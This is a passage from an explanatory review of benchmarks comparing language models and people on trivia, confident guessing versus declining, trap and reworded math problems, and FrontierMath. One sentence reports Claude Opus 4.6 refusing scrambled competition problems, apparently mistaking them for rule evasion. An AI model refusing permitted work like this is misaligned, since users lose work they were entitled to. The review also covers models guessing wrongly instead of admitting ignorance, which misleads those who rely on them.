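With the correction, the models knew about twice as much of the history as of the music. Mosolova and Seddah say the models are weak on everyday and popular culture, such as celebrities, music, movies and news. That is mostly right, but the models scored just as low on food and nature. For example, all 30 models got a question about where to find a pigeon's uropygial gland wrong. The questions in the low-scoring categories seem to be about small details that reference works repeat less often than dates and capitals. The researchers also suggest this explanation, and they found that 21% of the topics appear fewer than 100,000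 times in the 6 trillion tokens used to train one of the models. This is weak evidence, because there can be rare facts about a common topic, meaning facts that appear only a few times in the training text.

In their best-known contrast, all 30 models correctly gave the diameter of the huge golden sphere in Auroville, an experimental town in southern India. Only 4 correctly identified what is on the pin that Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, gets from a merchant at a market called the Hob. The pin shows a mockingjay, an invented bird that is the emblem of the series, so the fact is not obscure.

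If the 30 models had guessed blindly, about seven or eight would have got the Katniss question right, so something must have drawn them toward a wrong option. All 30 failed on 362 questions, or 4.2% of the total. Independent random guessing would produce only one or two such questions in the whole benchmark, since the chance of 30 wrong answers to one question would be 0.75³⁰, or about 0.02%. Models trained on similar text probably share the same wrong associations. The scoring method may also favor an option because it is short or a common phrase. Some of the official answers could be wrong too, since Mosolova and Seddah did not check every question.

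Access to a search engine raised Qwen3.5-9B's score from 47% to 79% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 51% to 63%. Most of the facts Qwen lacked were therefore on the web. The quizzes are also on the web, so a search could sometimes have turned up the exact question.

### Effects of language and date

The 30 models answered the same 3,300 questions more accurately in some languages than in others. Their average accuracy was 51% in English and French, 47% in Italian, 46% in German and Spanish and 45% in Dutch. Some of this difference is expected, because not every model had trained on every language. But Granite-8B, which supports all six, also scored higher in English (46%) than in the others (38% to 40%). Minerva-7B, built for Italian, scored 44% in Italian and 34% in German. A bilingual person who knows a fact would normally know it in both languages, while these models could often use it in only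 one.

Mosolova and Seddah also report that the average model answered 52% of the questions correctly in some languages and wrongly in others. Much of this inconsistency could come from guessing, since a model that picked at random in all six languages would be inconsistent on about 82% of the questions. The gaps in average accuracy are better evidence that language affects performance, because guessing works equally well in any language.

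The models did better on older subjects, averaging 61% on historical questions, 56% on questions about the 1950s and 1960s, and 49% on those about the 2010s and 2020s. Only 195 questions concern the 2020s, so events after the end of training can't explain much of the drop. The mix of subjects probably explains more. Within the categories for people and movies, accuracy changed little from decade to decade, which suggests that recent questions are harder largely because more of them are about celebrities and films. The dates are approximate, because Llama-70B assigned them and two human checkers found it right about 80% of the time.

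The results by continent also depend on the mix of questions. The European models did better on questions about Africa (57%) than on those about Europe (52%). The African questions include famous subjects like Ancient Egypt, while the European ones include French cheeses, Belgian beers and half-forgotten comedians.

### Five people and thirty models

To see whether people find the same questions hard, Mosolova and Seddah picked the models' six best and six worst topics. Five French-speaking colleagues, four French and one Belgian, answered the questions on all twelve topics. The easiest topics for the models included cities of the world, Alan Turing and Microsoft. The hardest included French cheeses, the comedian Jean-Marie Bigard, the explorer Mike Horn and the tennis player John McEnroe.

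The models scored higher than the people on the models' best topics and lower on their worst. On those worst topics, the people's accuracy fell gradually from beginner to expert questions, while the models stayed close to 25% at all three levels. One beginner question, for example, asks which industrial cheese comes in red wax. Most people in France have seen a Babybel, even if they couldn't name any variety on the expert list.

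The models' flat line is less surprising than it looks, because the researchers chose topics on which the models scored low. If a model's average on a topic is near chance, which is 25%, it can't have scored much higher at one level without scoring well below chance at another. Nobody picked out the topics on which the five people did worst. People may also score close to chance on some topics, even on the beginner questions, and for most people Alan Turing's career might be one of them.

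The pilot shows that a handful of French speakers know more than the average open-weight model on some topics. It can't show how many such topics there are, and five colleagues at a research institute are too few to represent people in general. It also doesn't show whether the result applies to frontier models. Claude Opus 4.8's 95% to 96% on *Jeopardy!* clues suggests that the gap has narrowed a lot for the strongest models, but those clues are in English and come from an American show that has probably never had a clue about Jean-Marie Bigard.

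### Not knowing and guessing

Neither TriviaRoomQA nor the *Jeopardy!* study distinguishes between admitting you don't know an answer and guessing wrong. Most tests give both zero points, but a confident wrong answer does more harm to anyone who relies on it. Watson computed a confidence value for each answer and responded only when that value was above a threshold, which is why it was right on 94.1% of the clues it attempted but only 75.4% of all clues.

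Whether a guess is worthwhile depends on the scoring. If a wrong answer loses no points, a guess with any chance of being right is better than a blank. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that most benchmarks work this way and so push developers toward models that attempt every question. In quizbowl, buzzing gains points on average when the chance of being right is above one in three. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one, the expected gain from a guess with probability p of being right is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is positive only when p is above one half.

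Artificial Analysis used that last rule in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test that measures guessing directly. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in six fields: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A program built on a language model wrote them from academic and industry sources. They are closer to what a professional might look up than to pub quiz questions, so the test can't show whether frontier models share the weakness on music and films.

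Models may decline to answer. The test's net score goes up for right answers and down for wrong ones, and declining leaves it unchanged. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* also lists what the company calls the hallucination rate. It is really a guess rate, the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining:

guess rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined).

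Suppose a model gets 60 questions out of 100 right and has a guess rate of 59%. It gives wrong answers to 59% of the other 40 questions, or about 24, and declines or gives a partly right answer to the remaining 16. About 24 of its 84 definite answers, or 29%, are therefore wrong. With the same 60 right answers and a guess rate of 4%, it would give only about two wrong answers, or 3% of its definite answers.

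Users can't tell from the guess rate alone how many wrong answers to expect. A much weaker model that got 20 questions right and guessed on 30% of the other 80 would also give 24 wrong answers, although its guess rate would be about half as high. And a model can have a low guess rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model with about 1.7 billion parameters, has the third-lowest rate on the company's list, at 8%.

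### Guess rates in 2025 and 2026

When the test came out in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis's list, at 57%, and Grok 4.20 had the lowest guess rate, at 17%. OpenAI's summer 2026 models still guessed on almost everything they didn't know. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a guess rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, and reported in September that GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51%, with no loss of accuracy.

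In October the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so rates from before and after the change are not strictly comparable. On the new version, the guess rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra was also the second most accurate model on the test, but it still guessed on most of the questions it missed.

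Google's models behave very differently. Gemini 4 Argon had a guess rate of 4% on the new version, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes the model's gains partly to fewer hallucinations. Gemini 4 Carbon matched Argon at medium effort and led the whole test in late October at high effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

Claude Fable 5.2 has since taken the lead, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its description suggests, Fable 5.2 answered about 12 questions in 100 wrongly. That is 57% of the 21 it did not get right, almost the same guess rate as GPT-6.2 Astra's. Fable 5.2 leads because it knows enough more to outweigh the penalty for its wrong guesses. Someone who can't check the answers might still prefer a model that knows somewhat less but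 rarely guesses.

### How often people guess wrongly

Artificial Analysis lists no human baseline for AA-Omniscience, so the 59% and the 4% can't be compared with a human figure. The other two tests don't provide one either, because the five people in the TriviaRoomQA pilot had to choose one of four options, as the models did, and the *Jeopardy!* study did not test people.

The nearest evidence is from the quizbowl tournaments of June 2025, where the expert players' buzzes were wrong less often than the AI agents'. That comparison uses the share of given answers that were wrong, not the guess rate. In the example with 60 right answers and 24 wrong ones, that share is 29% while the guess rate is 59%. Calculating the players' guess rate would also require knowing how often they stayed silent because they didn't know the answer, and a silent player may have been waiting for another clue or have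 buzzed too late.

Quizbowl players are also practiced at judging what they know, and they lose points for a wrong buzz. People without that practice might guess more often, especially when there is no penalty for a wrong answer. But they might guess less often on AA-Omniscience's questions, since most people would have no idea about a technical point of law and would probably say so. To find out, researchers would have to give people and models the same questions, the same freedom to decline and the same penalty for being wrong.

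## Mathematics problems with traps and altered wording

By 2024 the best language models could solve nearly all grade-school word problems, but they still looked weak when the problems were altered. Researchers took problems that models could solve, then changed the numbers, added an irrelevant sentence or inserted a contradiction, and compared the scores. Someone who understands a problem should be able to solve it with new numbers and notice when it stops making sense. A model whose score drops sharply may have been matching the question to similar ones in its training data.

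Many of these experiments start from GSM8K, a public collection of more than 8,000 grade-school problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The table shows one of these problems altered in the usual ways.

| Form | Problem | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May. How many does she sell in April and May together? | 48 + 24 = 72 |
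| New name and numbers | Rosa sells 86 clips in April and half as many in May. | 86 + 43 = 129 |
| Irrelevant sentence | Five of the clips that Natalia sells in May are slightly smaller than the rest. | Still 72 |
| Missing information | The question asks about April and June. | None, because June's sales are unknown |
| Contradiction | Natalia sells half as many clips in May as in April, which makes 30. | None, because half of 48 is 24 |

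The original and the version with missing information come from a published test, and the other rows are invented to show the design.

A lower score on altered problems counts against a model only if the changes didn't also make the problems harder or vaguer. The best check is to give people both the original and altered versions, which only some of the researchers did.

### Problems that have no answer

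Natalia's April-and-June problem comes from MathTrap, a benchmark that Zhao, Tong and colleagues built for their paper *Exploring the Compositional Deficiency of Large Language Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2024). They scored models on 155 items that they kept private to avoid contamination. Each item has an original problem, a version with a trap, and a simple question to test whether the test-taker knows the fact behind the trap.

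One original problem gives the perimeter of an equilateral triangle as 30 centimeters and asks for its area. The trap version adds that the triangle is 10 centimeters high. No such triangle exists, because its sides are 10 centimeters long and its height must be √3/2 times that, or about 8.7 centimeters. The simple question asks whether the height of an equilateral triangle can equal its side.

In the largest group of traps (38%), the contradiction only appears partway through solving the problem. For example, one problem asks for the integer solution of x² + x = 3, but neither solution, (−1 ± √13)/2, is an integer. Other traps depend on something undefined, such as the tangent of 90 degrees.

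The human baseline came from 43 science and engineering undergraduates at top universities. Each student got one original problem and one unrelated trap problem, with no warning about traps. They solved 97.6% of the original problems and handled 83.8% of the trap problems correctly. The researchers then told the students who had missed a trap that there might be one, and the score on trap problems rose to 95.1%.

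Zhao and colleagues divided the trap score by the original score to compare test-takers of different ability. A ratio of 100% would mean the traps made no difference.

| Test-taker | Original problems (%) | Trap problems (%) | Ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, not warned | 97.6 | 83.8 | 85.9 |
| o1-preview, on the web | 87.5 | 67.7 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4 | 70.3 | 36.0 | 51.2 |
| o1-preview, through the programming interface | 88.3 | 38.1 | 43.1 |
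| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.2 | 19.4 | 28.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 68.5 | 19.0 | 27.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.0 | 19.4 | 25.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 40.5 | 7.6 | 18.8 |

Most of the commercial models knew the relevant facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 93.9% of the simple questions correctly but handled only 19.4% of the traps correctly. A warning raised Claude 3 Opus from 19.0% to 40.7% and GPT-4 from 35.5% to 50.3%, but the models remained far behind the students. When the researchers added 1,000 trap problems to the training data of a small mathematical model, its trap score rose from about 6% to 29%, but its score on ordinary problems fell from 41% to 33%.

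The comparison has several weaknesses. The 43 students together can have tried at most 43 of the 155 trap problems, and a single answer changes their score by more than two percentage points. Some of the traps are debatable. One asks for the probability that five cards from a standard deck all have different suits, and zero is a valid answer because there are only four suits. The models' scores also depend on which model judges them. GPT-4 judged whether each model had spotted the trap, and when Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged instead, GPT-4's own trap score fell from 35.5% to 24.5%.

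Zhao and colleagues concluded that OpenAI's o1 handles traps better because it thinks longer. That conclusion depends on results from the web version, since o1-preview did hardly better than GPT-4 through the API. Still, none of these weaknesses could explain the students' 48-point lead over GPT-4.

### Combinatorics problems in five forms

The students also did better than every model on MathTrap's original problems. Nikolaiev, Stathopoulos and Teufel (2024), in *Can Language Models Rival Mathematics Students?*, found that models and students scored closer together in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting arrangements. Their test, Combi-Puzzles, has 25 problems, each written in five forms.

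One problem asks how many ways there are to divide nine white pearls among three girls, if some girls may get none. To count them, picture the nine pearls in a row with two dividers that separate the girls' shares. There are 11 positions and the dividers take two of them, so the answer is 11 × 10 / 2 = 55. The other four forms are:

- Mathematical: nine draws, with replacement, from an urn of three numbered balls.
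- Irrelevant details: the girls are professional free divers who can hold their breath for 8 to 10 minutes.
- Larger numbers: 13 girls and 54 pearls, which gives about 4.9 trillion ways.
- Story: three pirates search a captured ship for nine bars of gold.

The 35 participants were Ukrainian school pupils and undergraduates aged 13 to 18 who had competed in mathematics. The researchers put them in five groups of seven and gave each group all 25 problems, each in only one form, so no student could work out a problem by comparing versions. The comparison with models used only the five best students from each group, which raised the human baseline.

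| Form | GPT-4 Turbo (%) | Students (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 82 | 78 |
| Mathematical | 94 | 63 |
| Irrelevant details | 77 | 64 |
| Larger numbers | 67 | 70 |
| Story | 70 | 74 |
| All forms | 78 | 70 |

GPT-4 Turbo beat the students overall, and its lead on the mathematical form was statistically significant. The three other models did worse than the students, with overall scores from 18% to 51%. Nikolaiev and colleagues concluded that the changes in wording significantly affected GPT-4 but not the students. GPT-4's scores varied by 27 points across the forms.

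But the students' scores also varied, by 15 points. They scored 14 points lower on problems with irrelevant details than on the common form, while GPT-4 scored only 5 points lower. The test was probably too small to show reliably whether or not wording affects people.

Some of the rewriting may also have changed the problem. In the mathematical form, the question is how many distinct "sets" of balls are possible. Strictly speaking, repeats don't count in a set, so a student might answer seven instead of 55. If the pirates can tell the gold bars apart, there are 3⁹ = 19,683 ways to assign them. The students read Ukrainian translations, which may have been clearer or less clear than the English.

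### The bat and the ball

Psychologists wrote trick problems for people long before anyone tested language models on them. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The task is to find the price of the ball. Most people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, then x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10, so x = 0.05 and the ball costs 5 cents.

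This item is part of the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people check the first answer that comes to mind. The test has two other kinds of item. In one, five machines make five widgets in five minutes, and people must work out how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets (five minutes, not 100). In the other, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and people must work out when it covers half the lake (day 47, not day 24).

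These items and their solutions are all over the internet, so Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, used 150 new ones, 50 of each kind. One replaces the bat and ball with a potato and a camera. They also gave one item of each kind to each of 500 people recruited online, and excluded 45 who admitted using a language model or other help. They added GPT-4 in 2023.

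| Test-taker | Right answer (%) | Tempting wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38 | 55 |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5 | 80 |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 59 | 15 |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 96 | 0 |

GPT-3 gave the tempting wrong answer even more often than people did. Older and smaller models rarely gave it, but only because they couldn't work through the problems far enough to reach it. GPT-1, for example, answered one item with "a lot". GPT-4 did far better than the human participants, who were ordinary internet users rather than mathematics students.

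The ChatGPT models did better partly because they nearly always wrote chains of thought on these items, which GPT-3 never did. When the researchers told GPT-3 to use algebra, its right answers rose from 5% to 28% and its tempting wrong answers fell from 80% to 29%, but many of its answers were wrong in other ways. When they told GPT-4 to answer without explaining, it still got 88% right.

But a model can learn to pass such a test without doing any algebra. After seeing two solved widget problems, GPT-3 got 92% of the other widget problems right, because it only had to repeat the time given in the question. In the bat-and-ball problems, the answer is always half the difference between the two prices given. Training data that contains many of these puzzles could teach a model the same shortcuts.

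### The same puzzles with a different principle

Ma, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?*, looked for such shortcuts by changing the problems. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1.5 and the Chinese model GLM-4, and asked each model to think step by step.

The researchers started with problems like the lily-pad puzzle. In one, the number of people with a virus doubles every day, the whole city has it after six days, and the question is when half the city had it. The answer is one day earlier, on day 5. The models got 86.8% of these problems right on average. In a harder version, the number triples every three days, the whole city has the virus after 36 days, and the question is when 1/27 of the city had it. Since 27 = 3 × 3 × 3, the answer is three triplings, or nine days, earlier, on day 27. The average score fell to 53.1%, and to 20.9%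 when letters replaced some of the numbers. The researchers describe the harder version as changing only the numbers, but it also requires working out how many triplings make 27, while the original needs just one step back.

They then changed the principle but kept the wording similar. The virus now infected the same number of people each day, so half the city would have it after half the time, which is the tempting wrong answer to the original problem. The average score on these problems was 12.5%, and about half the errors came from using the original method. The bat-and-ball problems became questions about the distance to two places that share part of the route, so adding the distances counts the shared stretch twice. The average score fell from 99.1% to 1.5%, and nearly all the wrong answers came from adding the distances anyway. Altered versions of famous riddles cause the same kind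 of error.

OpenAI's o1-preview handled the changed numbers but averaged only 10.0% when the principle changed. It gave the answer to the original problem in 82.5% of its errors.

The comparison with people is much weaker. Ma and colleagues asked five researchers from their own laboratory to answer a fifth of the problems each and write out their working, so only one person tried each problem, and that person was used to careful work. Their scores rose when the virus spread at a constant rate and fell by only 14% on the shared routes. Internet users, who got 38% of the original puzzles right, might score very differently on the altered ones. People who answer without thinking would probably do better on the constant-rate version, since their first idea would be correct.

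### GSM-Symbolic and the small kiwis

The best-known study of altered wording is Apple's *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, October 2024). The researchers turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and filled each template in 50 ways. They gave the resulting 5,000 problems to 25 models, along with eight solved examples.

They also made the problems longer. One problem is to find the cost of a 60-minute phone call at $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The answer is 6 + 25 = $31. In a version with two added conditions, the price drops to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, and bills over $10 get a 25% discount. The call then costs 6 + 7.50 + 10.50 = $24, or $18 after the discount.

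In the hardest set, called GSM-NoOp, each problem has an added statement that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In its best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

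| Model | Original 100 (%) | New names and numbers (%) | Two additions (%) | Irrelevant statement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

New names and numbers made little difference to the strongest models, and o1-preview also handled the longer problems. The irrelevant statements lowered every model's accuracy. In a problem about school supplies, o1-preview took 10% off the prices because they had been 10% lower the year before, although the question was what the buyer should pay now. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same question, without the irrelevant statement, did not help most of them much.

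Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that current models could not reason logically and instead imitated steps from their training data. They wrote that changing the names in a problem would not confuse a grade-school student who understood the mathematics, but they did not test any students.

### Replies about statistics and ambiguous wording

One criticism of this result is that the small drop that came from new names and numbers could be chance. A model that is right 90% of the time in the long run can easily score anywhere from 84% to 96% on 100 questions, so its score could differ by a few points from its score on the original 100 by luck. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a 2025 tutorial in ICLR Blogposts, made this kind of argument. Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted in an appendix that their results would not be statistically significant on the tutorial's assumptions,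 but they didn't think such tests mattered much for their main point.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the open-weight models. Using a statistical method that allows for some templates being harder than others, they found a significant change in only eight models. They also found that, contrary to the original paper, the new problems contained larger numbers than the originals. When they accounted for number size, the drop was no longer significant in several of the eight.

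The causes also differed between models. Microsoft's small phi-2 model had no significant drop when it wrote a short program and let the computer do the arithmetic, so its trouble was probably with calculation. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral had a drop only with the original prompt, and Długosz and colleagues could explain that only by patterns learned in training. Their study covers old models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and leaves out the irrelevant statements, which caused the largest drops.

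*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that many of the "irrelevant" statements are ambiguous. If a teacher mentions that five kiwis were small, a student may reasonably suspect that they don't count, since the teacher would otherwise have no reason to mention their size.

Apple never released the GSM-NoOp problems, so the post's experiment used new ones. Claude Opus 4.6 added a statement meant to be irrelevant to each of 945 usable problems. GPT-5.5 then kept only the 117 problems whose added statements it judged truly irrelevant. On the full set, the drops in accuracy were about as large as in the Apple study. On the 117, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, which was indistinguishable from no loss.

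GPT-4o's result is especially informative because the version tested was the one current when the Apple paper came out. That 2024 model could evidently ignore extra information that was clearly irrelevant to the answer.

The filtering was very strict, however. It kept a remark that four of the boys were siblings of some of the girls, but it removed one that an item had been on sale for €12 the month before, although few people would use last month's price. GPT-5.5 judged 12% of the problems acceptable and another model 36%, and the two often disagreed. A language model may also call a statement ambiguous for the same reason that it would misuse it, and the filter would then remove the problems that fool models. Someone would have to give the removed problems to people to find out. The students in the Combi-Puzzles study lost more points than GPT-4 Turbo when the problem included irrelevant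 details, but those details were about free diving, and hardly anyone would have put them into a calculation.

### Reasoning models on altered problems

The newer reasoning models handle most changes in wording. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) made 4,473 altered versions of the same 100 problems the Apple study used, with changes of increasing strength. Some had misspellings, new phrasing, padding or irrelevant sentences. Golsefid tested four models, all fairly small or cheap, and two of them, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, date from 2025.

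On the unaltered problems, o4-mini got 98% right and Gemini 2.5 Flash 94%. With irrelevant sentences added, they scored about 97% and 95% on a measure that gives more weight to heavily altered problems. GPT-4o mini, from 2024, dropped from 89% to 68%. A language model had confirmed that the added sentences were irrelevant, so the result agrees with the LessWrong post.

When a problem could not be answered because essential information was missing, all four models flagged this in 92% to 95% of cases. When a problem rested on an impossible premise, the three commercial models flagged it in only 7% to 8% of cases and otherwise calculated an answer. Microsoft's phi4-mini flagged 47% of the impossible premises, although it did worst on the ordinary problems. Golsefid had told the models to give a final number, which may have made them less likely to flag impossible premises. But they had the same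 instruction when information was missing, and still flagged most of those problems.

This test is the closest follow-up to MathTrap's contradictions, and it suggests that reasoning models of 2025 still had that weakness. No people took the test, and GPT-4o mini marked the answers to the unanswerable problems. The test also did not include any of the strongest models of 2026.

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, tested some stronger models on harder problems with stranger alterations. The problems came from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. The researchers scrambled the text in 13 ways, for example by reversing the word order, alternating its words with those of a second problem, or writing it up and down the columns of a grid. Nearly every scrambled problem came with an explanation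 of how to decode it.

GPT-5.4 lost only 3% of accuracy on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Smaller open-weight models did much worse, with average losses of 53% for Nvidia's Nemotron-7B and 47% for a Qwen3 model. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety training led it to treat the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules.

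They call the decoding trivial for a person with pen and paper, but they didn't test this on anyone. Copying out a competition problem letter by letter from a grid would be slow, and a person would surely make some mistakes. The test is better evidence of how models read text than of whether they would beat people. But its results make it hard to argue that the strongest models of 2026 can only solve problems in a familiar format.

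A model's written working can also be wrong when its answer is right. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained small models on artificial word problems in which a program could check every step. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid steps.

### Language models on a standard IQ test

Intelligence tests are another way to compare verbal and mathematical ability, since psychologists already know how people score on them. Sherif Abdelkarim and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, gave 18 language models a self-scoring IQ test from 1996, which has verbal, numerical and visual parts and an average human score of 100. Petrova (2026) describes the results for the news site PsyPost in *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests*.

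The largest models scored the equivalent of 111 to 131, and those with about seven billion parameters scored 89 to 110. OpenAI's GPT-4 got 79% of the verbal questions right, but only 53% of the numerical ones. No model got more than 20% on finding the missing number in a pattern. The researchers think this is because the models have no external memory for intermediate results. Every model scored zero on one visual task, counting the shapes hidden in a larger pattern.

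The article appeared in June 2026, but the study tested GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing Chat, both from 2023, along with unnamed open models of various sizes. GPT-4 predates reasoning models, which can write out and test many possible rules before they answer a missing-number question. The 20% figure is therefore weak evidence about the models of late 2026, some of which can solve research-level mathematics problems.

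The verbal scores may also overstate reasoning ability. A test in print since 1996 could be in the training data, and synonym questions reward a large vocabulary, which any language model gets from pretraining. GPT-4's lead in the verbal part fits the 2020 results on MMLU, where GPT-3 did better in the social sciences than in subjects involving calculation.

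## Mathematicians against a model on FrontierMath, and what followed

The altered word problems needed only school mathematics. In November 2024, a month after Apple's study, Epoch AI released a far harder test called FrontierMath, with several hundred new problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. The problems range from undergraduate to research level, and a specialist typically needs hours or days to solve one. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that six leading models, including GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each solved less than 2% of the problems.

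Less than two years later, the best model solved nearly all of the hardest problems in the collection, and models had begun to settle questions that no mathematician had been able to answer. Between those two points, in a competition that Epoch AI held in 2025, a model and teams of mathematicians scored about the same.

### How the benchmark works

Every problem has one definite answer that a program can check, such as a whole number or a matrix (a table of numbers). The writers chose problems with large or complicated answers, so a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right. Models can write and run Python code before answering, and in the current version they can use up to a million tokens on each problem. The problems are unpublished, so models are less likely to have seen them in training, but OpenAI commissioned and owns the first 300 problems and has access to the solutions of all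 but 50.

Checking only the final answer with a program doesn't show whether the reasoning was sound. In 2025, Epoch AI asked 14 mathematicians to read OpenAI's o3-mini's complete reasoning on 29 FrontierMath problems, 13 of which the model had answered correctly. They agreed that it knew an enormous amount of mathematics, and on about two thirds of the problems they gave it at least 3 out of 5 for applying relevant theorems. But about 75% of the reasoning records contained hallucinations, often misremembered terms and formulas. In one case the model guessed a general rule, used it without trying to prove it and still got the right answer.

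A substantial minority of the correct answers involved such shortcuts, but most did not. The mathematicians' main criticism was that the model lacked creativity. One wrote that it tried a few favorite ideas and made no real progress once those ran out.

### Eight teams against o4-mini

To get a human baseline, Epoch AI brought together about 40 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Some were undergraduates with very strong competition records, and others had a graduate degree in mathematics or were working toward a PhD. They formed eight teams of four or five and had 4.5 hours to solve 23 problems. They could search the internet and write code, but they couldn't use generative AI or contact anyone outside their team. The winning team got $1,000.

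The teams competed against OpenAI's o4-mini at medium reasoning effort, which had one attempt at each problem. It solved five of the 23 problems (22%), while the average team solved 19%. Most teams solved between three and six (13% to 26%). Together, the teams solved eight (35%), including all five that the model solved.

The gap between 19% and 22% is less than one problem, so the result is a draw between the model and a typical team.

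Epoch AI chose the problems in a way that helped the human teams. FrontierMath covers most of modern mathematics, from number theory to differential geometry, and no mathematician knows all of it well, so a model trained on much of the published literature has a big advantage. Epoch AI mainly wanted to compare reasoning, so it picked seven general problems that a good undergraduate could attempt and 16 advanced ones in the participants' own fields (topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory). The teams would probably have done worse against the model on randomly selected FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI thought it very likely that models were already ahead of people on the full benchmark if breadth of knowledge counted.

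Other features of the competition held the teams back. None of the eight teams had an expert in each of the four advanced fields. A team of four or five working for 4.5 hours has about 20 hours of combined working time, or less than an hour per problem, and FrontierMath problems typically take specialists much longer. The model needed only 5 to 20 minutes per problem, and more time would probably have helped people more than the model. Advanced problems were worth two points and general problems one, so a team that wanted to win had a reason to spend time on problems it was less likely to solve.

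### How the human baseline moves

The combined figure of 35% makes up for gaps in a team's expertise, because a topology problem that a team without a topologist can't solve may still count if another team includes a topologist. But it also gives people eight attempts at each problem, while the model had one. If every team has an even chance on each of four problems, an average team solves two. The chance that all eight teams fail on a given problem is only 1 in 256, so the combined score is almost certainly four.

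Luck of this kind seems to have played a limited part. The eight teams gave about 35 correct answers between them, all on the same eight problems, so on average four or five teams solved each one. If every team had had an independent 19% chance on every problem, the teams together would have solved about 81% of them. Most of the problems were therefore either within reach of several teams or beyond all of them. Epoch AI estimated that people's real performance in the competition was between the two figures, at about 20% to 30%.

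The competition also had a larger share of hard problems than the full benchmark. Four of its problems were at undergraduate level, three at graduate level and 16 at research level, which is 17%, 13% and 70%. In the full benchmark of the time, the shares were 20%, 40% and 40%. Epoch AI adjusted for this by working out the share of problems solved at each level and weighting it by the full benchmark's mix:

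adjusted score = 0.2 × undergraduate + 0.4 × graduate + 0.4 × research.

For example, a team that solved two undergraduate problems, one graduate problem and one research problem would have a plain score of 4 out of 23, or 17%. Its adjusted score would be 0.2 × 2/4 + 0.4 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 1/16, or about 26%.

| Way of counting | People (%) | o4-mini (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19 | 22 |
| Solved by at least one team | 35 | 22 |
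| Average team, adjusted for difficulty | 30 | 37 |
| Solved by at least one team, adjusted | 52 | 37 |
| Average team, eight problems needing little background | about 50 | about 50 |
| Solved by at least one team, same eight problems | 75 | about 50 |

Epoch AI's human baseline ranges from 19% to 75%, depending on the counting method. By every method, the model did about as well as the average team or better, and worse than the eight teams combined.

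The adjusted scores are uncertain, as Epoch AI acknowledged. Three graduate problems carry 40% of the weight, so each is worth about 13 points instead of the usual four. The same adjustment predicts that o4-mini would score 37% on the full benchmark, but it scored 19%. The easier problems in the competition were probably easier than most others at their level. If that inflated the human scores by the same factor as o4-mini's, they would drop from 30% and 52% to about 15% and 27%.

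Epoch AI nevertheless settled on a human baseline of 30% to 50% for the full benchmark, and concluded that models were not yet superhuman on FrontierMath but probably would be by the end of 2025. The adjusted human figures are comparable to the model's adjusted score of 37%, which falls within that range, not to its 19%.

### Errors in 42% of the problems

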